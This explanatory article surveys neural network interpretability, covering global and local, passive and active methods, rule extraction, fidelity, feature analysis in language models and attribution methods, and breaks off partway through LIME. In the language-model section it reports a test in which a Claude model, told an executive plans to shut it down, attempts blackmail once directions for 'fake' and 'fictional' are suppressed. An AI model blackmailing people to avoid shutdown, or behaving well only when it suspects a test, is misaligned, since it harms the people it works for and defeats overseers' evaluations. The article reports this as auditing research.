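# Global and Local, Passive and Active Interpretability of Neural Networks, and the Place of Query-Based Rule Extraction

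## What the two distinctions mean

Interpretability research looks for ways to make the behaviour of trained neural networks understandable to people. Researchers commonly classify its methods by how much of the network's behaviour they explain and by whether they change the network. A *global* method describes what the network does over its whole range of inputs, or a stated part of that range, while a *local* method explains the output on one input. A *passive* method analyses a network after training without changing it, while an *active* method changes the network's design or training to make the resulting network easier to understand. The two distinctions are independent, and methods exist for all four combinations.

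### A trained network and its weights

A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers, the inputs, into an output such as a class label. The inputs may be the brightness values of an image's pixels, or ones and zeros that record whether a thing has some property. Inside are layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by factors called weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function:

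y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the unit's inputs, the w's are its weights, b is the constant, and σ is often a curve that maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. The result goes to the next layer. Units between the network's inputs and its output are called hidden units. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the outputs mostly match the labels, and after that the weights stay fixed.

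A network with a single unit is enough to show the problem. Suppose it judges descriptions of things and has four inputs, *horse*, *wings*, *pegasus* and *barn*, each of them 1 if the property holds and 0 if it does not. It computes

score = 1.5 − horse − wings + pegasus

and accepts the description when the score is above 0. *Barn* has weight 0 and so makes no difference. A setting of all the inputs to true or false is an *assignment*, and four inputs allow 16 of them. (A *partial assignment* leaves some inputs unknown.) The scores come out as follows, whatever the value of *barn*.

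| | Without pegasus | With pegasus |
|---|---|---|
| Neither horse nor wings | 1.5, accept | 2.5, accept |
| Horse or wings, not both | 0.5, accept | 1.5, accept |
| Horse and wings | −0.5, reject | 0.5, accept |

The network rejects only descriptions that include *horse* and *wings* but not *pegasus*. These are 2 of the 16 possible assignments, since *barn* can take either value. Rejecting them is equivalent to applying the rule that any horse with wings must also be a pegasus.

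That rule is hard to see in the weights. The weight of −1 on *horse* lowers the score, which suggests that being a horse counts against a description, but *horse* alone never leads to a rejection. Finding the rule requires checking combinations of inputs against the threshold. This takes a minute with four inputs, but the number of candidate conditions grows as 3ⁿ for n true-or-false inputs, as Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, because each input can appear in a condition as true, appear as false, or not appear at all. A single unit with four inputs has 81 candidates, and one with twenty has about 3.5 billion. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has 62 million parameters. A single prediction by a network can take millions of multiplications, and Molnar, in the book chapter *Methods Overview*, sees no chance of a human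 following the exact path from input to output.

Apart from its size, a network with several layers is hard to interpret because most of its weights apply to the outputs of hidden units, which have no names, so no single number measures how much *horse* matters. Even when a weight applies to a named input, its meaning depends on what else is in the model. In an example from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), the weight linking flu risk to vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

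Interpretability matters even when a network predicts well. Lipton also recounts an example from work by Caruana and colleagues, in which a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low. Testing the model on more data from the same source would not have revealed the problem, since the pattern holds there too, so somebody had to find out what the model had learned.

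### One definition and three dimensions

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human, and acknowledged that "explanation" still lacked a formal definition. Zhang and colleagues adapt this to "the ability to provide explanations in understandable terms to a human". They say explanations should ideally be if-then rules, or at least supply the elements from which a reader can build such rules. The understandable terms should come from knowledge of the task, such as image patches instead of single pixels, or words instead of the numeric vectors that represent them inside a network.

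The definition sets no limit on length. It counts the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, along with a very deep decision tree (a chart of successive yes-or-no tests that ends in a label), although nobody can hold either in mind. Lipton applies a stricter test, which he calls simulatability: whether a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. He concludes that an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The difference matters for methods that turn networks into rules, since ten thousand extracted rules would satisfy the definition but fail Lipton's test. The two positions are closer in practice, because Zhang and colleagues also warn, when they compare methods, that rules without a limit on their complexity are of no practical use.

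Their survey sorts methods along three dimensions. The timing dimension has two values, passive and active. Passive methods are applied after training. Active methods intervene earlier, either by adding structure to the network or, most often, by adding a penalty to the training loss that favours more easily explained networks. The distinction depends on whether the method changes the network, so a procedure that feeds a trained network a million inputs it selects is still passive, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

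Another dimension is the type of explanation, which Zhang and colleagues rank by explanatory power. From weakest to strongest, the types are:

- *Examples.* The method points to other inputs that the network treats alike. For the rejected description "horse, wings", a fitting example is "horse, wings, barn", which the network also rejects.
- *Attribution.* Each input feature gets a score for its contribution to the output. For a description with *horse*, *wings* and *pegasus*, one simple attribution multiplies each input by its weight and gives −1, −1 and +1, with 0 for *barn*. For an image the scores form a saliency map, a mask that highlights the influential pixels.
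- *Hidden semantics.* The method finds out what a hidden unit responds to. In a network that classifies animals, one unit may respond strongly to heads.
- *Rules.* The method states conditions and what follows from them, as a list of if-then rules or as a decision tree.

The argument for this order is that a rule is a complete statement, whereas a person has to interpret a saliency map to produce one ("it chose this label because of that region"). This is a reasonable argument about form, but it does not show that people who read rules understand networks better than people who look at saliency maps.

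The remaining dimension is scope, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a scale. For the network above, a local explanation might be that it accepted this particular horse because the description has no wings. A global explanation is the full rule that the network rejects exactly the descriptions with *horse* and *wings* but no *pegasus*. *Semi-local* explanations fall in between and cover a group or neighbourhood of similar inputs. An example is the statement that the network accepts every description with *pegasus*, which covers 8 assignments. Surveys sometimes disagree about where a method falls on the scale. Anchors, for example, looks for an if-then rule under which a prediction almost never changes. Zhang and colleagues classify it as semi-local, Molnar classifies it as local, and Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) mark it as both local and global in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation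 Methods for Black Box Models*.

With semi-local methods left aside, scope and timing give four cells, and the survey has methods in each.

| | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Trepan | LIME |
| Active | Tree regularization | ExpO |

Trepan grows a decision tree that imitates a trained network. LIME fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the network's behaviour around one input. Tree regularization penalises a network during training if imitating it takes a deep decision tree. ExpO uses a training penalty to make the attributions for single inputs more faithful and stable. Zhang and colleagues list eight active methods and several dozen passive ones, and they call the active approach underexplored.

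Query-based rule extraction, which learns if-then rules by querying a trained network with chosen inputs, is global and passive. *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks with Partial Interpretations* (Persia and Ozaki, 2022) treats the network as a teacher that a learner queries to find the rules. The "partial interpretations" in the title are partial assignments. Logicians call an assignment an interpretation, and this sense of the word is unrelated to interpreting a network.

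### Where the distinctions come from

Efforts to classify such methods predate deep learning. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, reviewed ways of turning trained networks into rules, on the premise that networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Their scheme classifies methods by how much they use the network's internals. *Decompositional* methods read the weights and hidden units, while *pedagogical* methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules only from its inputs and outputs. Some methods combine the two. The scheme caught on quickly, and *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) calls it the "ADT taxonomy", after the initials of the survey's three authors.

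On the pegasus network, a decompositional method would take the weights −1, −1 and +1 and the constant 1.5 and search for combinations that push the score to 0 or below. A pedagogical method would run the 16 assignments and record which ones the network rejects. Both arrive at the same rule and neither changes the network, so the 1995 split is a division among passive methods, not between passive and active ones. The closest modern distinction is between model-specific methods, which use the internals of one kind of model, and model-agnostic methods, which work on any model. Zhang and colleagues list Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N method, a decompositional technique, as passive, but it simplifies and retrains the network before reading off the rules, so strictly it explains an altered network.

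Lipton made the term *post hoc* central to the discussion. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. His main argument for post hoc explanation is that it does not reduce predictive performance, because the opaque model stays in place. He adds that it is the only kind of interpretability humans have, since people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another. He did not treat the division as absolute, because some post hoc analyses try to establish what a model's parameters mean, an aim he counts under transparency. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still classifies its candidate models by his finer levels of transparency and, for example, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

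The distinction between global and local interpretability began differently, as a hypothesis by Doshi-Velez and Kim about what people need from an explanation. A scientist who wants to know which features govern galaxy formation needs general patterns, as does someone looking for bias in a system. A rejected loan applicant needs the reasons for one decision. On this reading, the task determines which scope is needed, and even an excellent method is unsuitable if its explanations have the wrong scope.

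Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, turned these ideas into formal problems. Let b be a black-box predictor and D a set of data records. *Model explanation* means using b and D to find a comprehensible predictor that mimics b everywhere. *Outcome explanation* means finding only the reasons for b's output on one record x. *Inspection* means producing a picture or text that shows some aspect of b's behaviour, such as how the output changes as one input varies. *Transparent box design* means training a predictor on D, without b, that people can understand from the start. Query-based extraction depends on whether the person explaining a black box may query it at will or has only a fixed set of past decisions. Guidotti and colleagues raise this question but set it aside for lack of literature.

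Most of the competing terms map onto the two distinctions. Model explanation is global and outcome explanation is local. "Post hoc" means passive, and so does "black-box explanation" as Bodria and colleagues use it. The usual counterparts of "active" are "intrinsic", "by design" and "self-interpretable", but they match less closely because interpretability by design also covers alternatives to neural networks, such as linear regression and decision trees, which are among Molnar's examples. An active method in the sense of Zhang and colleagues still produces a neural network, one that training or design has made easier to read. Bodria and colleagues also report a survey that uses "passive" and "active" for a different distinction, where "passive" describes a model that makes sense to an observer as it stands and "active" describes any step taken to clarify a model.

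Later work still uses these terms. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) divides methods into passive ("post-hoc") ones, which do not alter the recognition model, and active ("intrinsic") ones, which build interpretability into it. It also keeps the scale of local, semi-local and global. According to the survey, a clinician reading a medical image typically needs an explanation of a single diagnosis, whereas a safety-critical system may need an account of its complete decision logic. In theoretical work, *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) cites Zhang and colleagues for the local and global notions of scope and studies how hard it is to compute explanations of each kind.

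### Fidelity and accuracy

Many passive methods, including Trepan and LIME, use a *surrogate*, which is a simpler model (such as a decision tree or a rule set) that imitates the network. A surrogate's *accuracy* is the share of inputs on which it gives the true label, and its *fidelity* is the share on which it gives the same output as the network, correct or not. Guidotti and colleagues define fidelity by the same calculation as accuracy, with the black box's predictions in place of the true labels. *Understanding the data*, a tutorial on rule extraction that draws on the 1995 survey, also lists accuracy and fidelity as separate aspects of a rule set's quality, along with comprehensibility and consistency.

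The pegasus network shows how much they can differ. Suppose its builder wanted it to accept a description exactly when *pegasus* is present and both *horse* and *wings* are too, or when *pegasus* is absent and at least one of the other two is missing. By that standard, the network should accept 8 of the 16 assignments. It accepts all 8 and correctly rejects 2 others, but it also accepts 6 that it should reject, in which *pegasus* is present but *horse*, *wings* or both are missing. Its accuracy is therefore 10 out of 16, or 62.5%.

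One surrogate is the rule the network follows, "reject if horse and wings and no pegasus, otherwise accept". It has a fidelity of 100% but an accuracy of only 62.5%, because it copies the network's mistakes. Another is the rule the builder wanted, which has an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 62.5%. It is a bad account of the network because anyone who relied on it would never learn of the 6 wrong acceptances. A person who wants to know what the network does should therefore prefer the first rule, although the second is better for making correct predictions.

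The last surrogate is "accept everything". It agrees with the network on 14 of 16 assignments, a fidelity of 87.5%, but contains no information about *horse*, *wings* or *pegasus*. High fidelity can therefore reflect nothing more than a network that gives the same answer most of the time. Fidelity also depends on the inputs tested. On a test set that contains no winged horse without *pegasus*, "accept everything" has a fidelity of 100%, even though it misses the only case the network rejects.

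## Explaining a trained network as a whole

A complete statement of what a network does lets people check the network before relying on it. If a hospital had extracted rules from the pneumonia model that Lipton describes, one rule would have lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma, and a doctor reading the rules could have objected before the model affected anyone's treatment. Explanations of single predictions would have exposed the problem only if someone happened to look at the explanation for a patient with asthma.

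A global explanation also lets a reader answer questions about all inputs at once. Suppose the pegasus network must never reject a description containing *pegasus*. The rule "if horse and wings and not pegasus, reject" shows that it meets this requirement, because the network rejects only when *pegasus* is absent. Without the rule, a checker would have to try all 8 assignments that contain *pegasus*, which would be infeasible for a network with hundreds of inputs.

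Scientists also have reason to want an explanation of the whole network, because it could contain knowledge that is new to their field. Zhang and colleagues argue that a network that outperforms older models in a field such as genomics must have found knowledge that those models lacked. This does not always follow, since the asthma pattern also improved predictions but was not a discovery about asthma. Still, a stated rule gives a biologist something to test. Regulators have a similar interest because, according to the survey, approval of a new drug usually requires an account of the biological mechanism as well as clinical results.

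Passive methods also let people examine the same network that will run. But an explanation can support these uses only if it is true of the network. A rule set with 99% fidelity does not prove that the network never does something, because the network may do it on the other 1% of inputs.

### Reading rules from the weights

Decompositional methods analyze the network unit by unit. Fu's KT algorithm, one of the earliest, treats each unit as either on (output near 1) or off (output near 0) and searches for combinations of inputs that guarantee either state. For n inputs, a naive search must check all 3ⁿ candidates.

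KT uses the sign of each input's weight to remove one of the input's three options (true, false or absent). An input with a positive weight can only raise the score, so a rule for switching the unit on either requires that input to be true or omits it. Likewise, the rule either requires an input with a negative weight to be false or omits it. This leaves 2ⁿ candidate rules for n inputs, so ten inputs give 1,024 candidates instead of 59,049. The shortcut loses nothing, because a valid rule stays valid when a counterproductive condition is dropped. For rules that switch the unit off, the signs swap roles.

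On the pegasus network, where score = 1.5 − horse − wings + pegasus, the search for a rejection rule goes as follows.

1. Sort the inputs by sign. *Horse* and *wings* have negative weights and *pegasus* has a positive one. *Barn* has weight 0 and drops out.
2. Ignore the positive input and look for combinations of negative ones that bring the score to 0 or below. *Horse* alone gives 0.5, and so does *wings* alone. Both together give −0.5, which is enough.
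3. Bring the positive input back. With *pegasus* present the score rises to 0.5 and the network accepts, so *pegasus* has to be absent.
4. Write down the result: if horse and wings and not pegasus, reject.

The search for acceptance rules starts from the positive input instead and produces three: accept if not horse, accept if not wings, and accept if pegasus. Together they cover the other 14 assignments.

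With several layers, KT first extracts rules for each unit separately. It then takes the rules for the output and replaces each hidden unit in them with the conditions that switch that unit on, until only inputs remain. This works well when hidden units output values close to 0 or 1. A unit that often outputs 0.5 fits neither case, and the resulting errors build up from layer to layer.

The number of candidates also still doubles with every added input. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, trained a network to recognise promoters, the short DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene. The network had 228 inputs, one for each of the four possible nucleotides at each of 57 positions. No program can try 2²²⁸ combinations. Practical versions of the search limit the number of conditions per rule or the number of rules, so they may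 miss some rules. Even with a limit, Towell and Shavlik obtained 322 rules for the promoter network from a search of this type.

They noticed that many such rules were variations on one pattern, and designed a method to look for it directly. This pattern, the *M-of-N rule*, has the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold, then …". The three acceptance rules for the pegasus network can be combined into one M-of-N rule: accept if at least 1 of "not horse", "not wings" and "pegasus" holds. This is possible because the three weights have the same size, so each condition counts equally towards the threshold.

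Real weights are seldom exactly equal, so the method groups a unit's incoming weights by similarity and replaces each weight with the average of its group. It then deletes groups that never affect whether the unit switches on, retrains the units' constants with the weights frozen, and translates what remains into rules. In one of Towell and Shavlik's examples, a unit has four inputs with an average weight of 1.1 and three with an average of 6.1. The four small weights can never change whether the unit switches on, so the method deletes them and the unit becomes "2 of these 3". Running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, whereas the time for the subset search grows exponentially.

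Towell and Shavlik tested the method on promoters and on splice junctions, the points where cells cut unneeded stretches out of a genetic sequence. On new examples, the rules were about as accurate as the networks. On the training examples, they matched the network's answer 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, compared with 87% and 86% for the subset search. But when the network was wrong, agreement fell to 10% for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. An auditor most needs to see these cases, but they barely affect the overall figures because networks make few mistakes on their training examples.

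These networks were also unusually easy to interpret. Towell and Shavlik had built them from existing biological rules, so every important hidden unit had a name before training, and they assumed that training did not change its meaning. Hidden units in a network that starts from random weights have no such names.

NeuroRule relaxes the assumption that hidden units are either on or off. As Zhang and colleagues outline it, the procedure has three steps:

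- *Prune.* Train the network and remove the connections it can do without.
- *Discretise.* Cluster the values that each hidden unit takes. If a unit's outputs gather around 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, the procedure treats it as having three settings.
- *Extract.* Find rules that lead from the hidden settings to the output and from the inputs to the hidden settings, then substitute to eliminate the hidden units.

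*Extracting Propositions from Trained Neural Networks* (Tsukimoto, 1997) approximates each unit of a network by a logical formula. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and does not depend on how the network was trained. But approximating each unit does not guarantee an accurate approximation of the whole network.

### Rules that match the network exactly

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) claims such a guarantee: its rules make the same prediction as the network on any input. The method relies on a property of the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common unit in modern networks, which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. This unit is *piecewise linear*, though not a switch. Its inputs divide into regions, and within each region its output is a weighted sum. Sums of piecewise linear functions are also piecewise linear, so the property carries through every layer.

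Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a network that classifies tomatoes as ripe or not by colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). It has two hidden units. Let *red* be 1 for a red tomato and 0 for a yellow one, and let *large* be 1 for medium or big and 0 for small. Because a tomato has exactly one colour and one size, the hidden units simplify to

n₁ = ReLU(3·red + large − 3)

n₂ = ReLU(red + large − 1)

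Both are 0 for a yellow tomato and equal *large* for a red one. The network outputs "ripe" when n₁ + n₂ − 1 is at least 0, which happens only if the tomato is red and either medium or big. NN2Rules automates this case analysis. For each unit, it lists conditions on the inputs, each paired with the weighted sum that applies under that condition, and it combines these lists layer by layer up to the output.

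The guarantee holds only if the network chooses between two classes, every input is a category, and the hidden units are ReLUs. Numbers such as age must therefore be put into bins before training. The method can also handle older sigmoid units, whose output follows a smooth curve from 0 to 1, but only by approximating them with on-off switches. The match is then exact for the approximation, but not necessarily for the network.

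The method's main drawback is the length of its rule list. Lal and Mithal ran it on four public data sets, each time with a network that had two hidden layers of 6 and 3 units. They also tried a pruned list, which keeps only the rules that apply to at least one training record.

| Data set | Rules, full list | Rules, pruned list | Fidelity of pruned list | Its fidelity where the network errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
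| Adult Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

A network with nine hidden units produced 12,802 rules for the income data. A list of all the distinct positive cases in the training data would need only 1,793 entries, although it would not cover unseen combinations. Part of the excess arises because the algorithm requires every rule to mention the features in a fixed order, which splits some short rules into many longer ones. Pruning helps a lot with the income data. For Nursery it removes only 38 rules, and the list still matches the network on 98.5% of test cases, but on the cases the network gets wrong, it matches barely more than half the time. Towell and Shavlik's rules had the same weakness, which here comes from using training data to decide which rules to keep.

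Exact rules exist for small networks, but they can be too long to read, and shortening them may remove the part an auditor needs. The problem is worse for larger networks. Zhang and colleagues think a single decision tree is unlikely to be able to approximate a deep network faithfully, and note that newer rule methods mostly produce local or semi-local explanations instead.

### Giving meaning to hidden units

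Another way to describe a whole network is to find out what its internal parts respond to. This does not produce a full rule for the output, but it works on networks far too large for rule extraction, including those that process images.

*Activation maximisation* looks for the input that excites a chosen unit most:

x* = arg maxₓ [act(x; θ) − λΩ(x)]

Here act(x; θ) is the unit's activation on input x, θ is the network's weights, Ω is a penalty on unnatural inputs and λ sets its strength. The penalty matters because there are so many possible inputs. Even at 28 by 28 pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images, nearly all of them meaningless, and without the penalty the search tends to end at something that looks like noise. One common penalty discourages sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Others use a second network that has learned what natural images look like.

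The pegasus network shows why a maximum can mislead. Its score is highest, at 2.5, for a pegasus that is neither a horse nor winged. No such thing exists, and the result does not reveal that the network rejects winged horses without *pegasus*. Penalizing impossible descriptions would produce a more sensible answer, but that answer would partly reflect the penalty.

*Network Dissection* compares units with a fixed vocabulary of concepts instead. Bau and colleagues, who developed it, collected images in which every pixel carries labels for objects, materials and other visual concepts. For a unit k and a concept c, they mark the region where the unit is strongly active, M, and the region that shows the concept, L, and compute

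IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

that is, the shared area divided by the combined area, with both sums taken over the images. If a unit is active on 300 pixels, a car covers 500 and 200 of these coincide, the combined area is 600 and the score is 0.33. A score of 1 would mean that the unit is active exactly where there are cars. The method assumes that concepts belong to single units, and that is often false. Zhang and colleagues report later experiments by Fong and Vedaldi in which one concept usually took several units to represent.

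Concept activation vectors avoid this assumption by working with directions in a whole layer. To test whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, a researcher collects pictures with and without stripes and records the layer's activations for each. A flat boundary separates the two groups, and the vector v at right angles to it points towards "more stripes". The method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), then measures how the zebra score f responds to a tiny step in that direction from the layer's activation h(x):

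sensitivity = ∇f(h(x)) · v

Combining the results over many images shows how the concept affects the class in general. Zhang and colleagues list TCAV as global attribution because it scores a concept's effect on the output, rather than only identifying what the network represents. But it can only test concepts that a researcher has thought of. Testing for concepts would have revealed the asthma problem only to someone who already suspected that asthma mattered.

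### Features inside language models

*Sparse autoencoders* look for concepts that nobody has specified in advance. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token every layer produces a long list of numbers, its activation h. Many researchers think that such an activation is a sum of a few meaningful directions drawn from a very large stock:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

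Each d is a direction, called a feature, and for any one activation nearly all the coefficients a are 0. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns the directions by reconstructing many activations with as few non-zero coefficients as it can. The method is passive because it leaves the language model unchanged. However, training the autoencoder takes a lot of computation, and the features it learns are unlabeled, so a person or another model has to look at the texts that activate each one and propose a description.

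Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, get names directly from the model's vocabulary. They studied the Claude models of the AI company Anthropic, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their *Jacobian lens* measures how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ would affect the model's final layer, at the same token and at all later ones, and averages this over a thousand texts:

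J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Multiplying the result by the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer into words gives one direction per vocabulary token. The direction for "spider" is the change in activation that, on average across contexts, makes the model more likely to produce "spider" now or later. Averaging is essential because it separates a general tendency to produce a word from effects specific to one text.

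Their main evidence comes from changing activations and observing the output. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens at intermediate layers although it is in neither the text nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" component with "ant" changes the answer to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the intended new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The model can also use one representation for several purposes. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that a single swap of "France" for "China" changes the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.

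The directions account for only a small part of the model's activity. About 25 are active at a time, and together they never explain more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Most sparse-autoencoder features lie outside them, including many that are concerned with syntax and bookkeeping. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active directions at each token across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. In another test, they swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while the model worked on a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

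Even this partial view can be useful for auditing. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and finds material it could use to blackmail the executive who plans to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed the directions for these and related words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. A tester who saw only the unaltered model's outputs would have had no sign of this. Most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic's researchers and models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

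A catalogue of features, whether from a sparse autoencoder or from the Jacobian lens, is global because each direction keeps its interpretation across inputs, but it does not give a rule for the output. Knowing that a direction stands for "spider" is not enough to know when it becomes active, what it combines with or which answer follows. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens gives a flat list of concepts without showing how they relate, covers only concepts with a single-token name, and may miss well-practised behaviour, possibly including harmful behaviour. Such a catalogue cannot be used to prove that a model never does something, whereas the extracted rule proves that the pegasus network never rejects a description with *pegasus*. Attribution graphs supply some of the missing connections by tracing which features led to an output, but each graph describes the computation for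 a single input.

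## Explaining single predictions

A full rule list like Lal and Mithal's can run to thousands of entries, but a person classified by a network needs to know only why it classified their own record as it did. European data protection law also centres on the single decision, and people need the reasons for a decision to contest it. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and requires the organisation responsible to safeguard their right to contest a decision and to obtain human intervention.

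A network that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still be simple near one input. Because a network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, a single linear formula describes it exactly near almost any input, though the region where the formula holds may be tiny. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) requires an explanation to match the network's behaviour near the input, a property it calls local fidelity. A feature that matters near one input may not matter overall, and vice versa.

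"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out posts. The explanation of one prediction showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". Because the word was so common, a reader would probably find this problem after looking at a few predictions, but would be less likely to find a rarer fault that way.

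### Gradients and what a zero hides

The simplest local attribution is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output f changes when input xᵢ changes slightly. *Saliency maps* like those in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) compute it for every pixel of one image in a single backward pass through the network. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the input's value, as one would multiply weights by inputs in a linear model.

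Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, show where this fails, using a network with two inputs:

y = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

At the input (1, 1), the sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1. A small change to either input leaves y at 1, so both gradients are 0, and multiplying them by the inputs still gives 0. Deleting one input at a time also leaves y at 1, because the other input is enough to reach the cap. Setting both inputs to 0 makes y 0, so together they account for the whole output, yet all three methods give each input a score of 0.

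The pegasus network ignores *barn*, so *barn* also has a gradient of 0. A zero gradient can therefore mean either that an input makes no difference or that it contributes to an output already at its limit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) reports that in practice the second case makes gradients focus on irrelevant features.

### Dividing up the difference from a reference

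The remedy is to compare the input x with a reference input x′, such as a black image, and to divide the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the features. *Integrated gradients*, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the reference to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the two-input network with reference (0, 0), the line consists of the points (α, α), where the inputs sum to 2α. Both gradients are 1 until α reaches 0.5, when the sum reaches the cap, and 0 after that. The integral is therefore 0.5 for each input, and since each input changes by 1, each gets a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the difference between f(1, 1) and f(0, 0). This property, called *completeness*, holds for integrated gradients in general.

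*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features. Let F be the set of all features and v(S) the output when only the features in S are present. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

with the sum taken over all sets S that do not contain i. This is the average change in output when i is added, over every order in which the features could be added. The example has two orders. If x₁ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ comes first, it gets the whole 1. The average is again 0.5 each.

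The two methods do not always agree. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), again with reference (0, 0), integrated gradients give 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the line. Shapley values give 0.5 to each, since the output stays at 0 until both are present. Each method nevertheless has a proof of uniqueness. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties:

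- *Local accuracy.* The scores, together with a base value, add up to the network's output.
- *Missingness.* Absent features get no score.
- *Consistency.* If a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, its score does not fall.

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients are the only single-path method that treats interchangeable inputs alike. They acknowledge that Shapley values, which average over many paths, satisfy the same axioms. They also call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one method's answer over the other's for min(x₁, x₂). The proofs therefore rule out many other methods but don't establish which of these two is right.

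The methods also differ in how much computation they need. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and 10,000! possible orders, so Shapley values must be approximated, for example by sampling, while integrated gradients need 20 to 300 calls to the network. Shapley values also require outputs for mixtures of the input and the reference, some of which may be unlike anything in the training data. Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, DeepLIFT, is faster than both because it sends differences from the reference backwards through the network in one pass. In the two-input example, it also gives 0.5 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, because the result depends on how the units are arranged.

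All these methods depend on the reference. The pegasus network computes score = 1.5 − horse − wings + pegasus. Because this is linear, integrated gradients and Shapley values both assign each feature its weight times its difference from the reference. For the rejected description "horse, wings", whose score is −0.5, each of three references gives a different explanation.

| Reference | Its score | *horse* | *wings* | *pegasus* | *barn* |
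|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty description | 1.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| All four present | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Average of all 16 assignments | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The horse and the wings are the problem when the reference is an empty description, but the missing *pegasus* is the only problem when the reference is a description that has everything. Both answers are correct, so a person must know the reference to interpret the scores. A black reference image gives every black pixel a score of 0, even if the network relies on those pixels being black. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to choose the reference by deciding what they want to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues average the scores over several shuffled versions of the original.

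### Fitting a simple model around one input

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, does not need access to a model's gradients or weights. For a text, it works as follows.

1. Describe the text by which words are present.
2. Remove words at random to make many variants, and record the network's output f(z) on each variant z.
3. Give each variant a weight that falls with its distance D from the original x: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). The width σ sets how far the neighbourhood extends.
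4. Select at most K words and fit a linear model g to them by minimising Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))².

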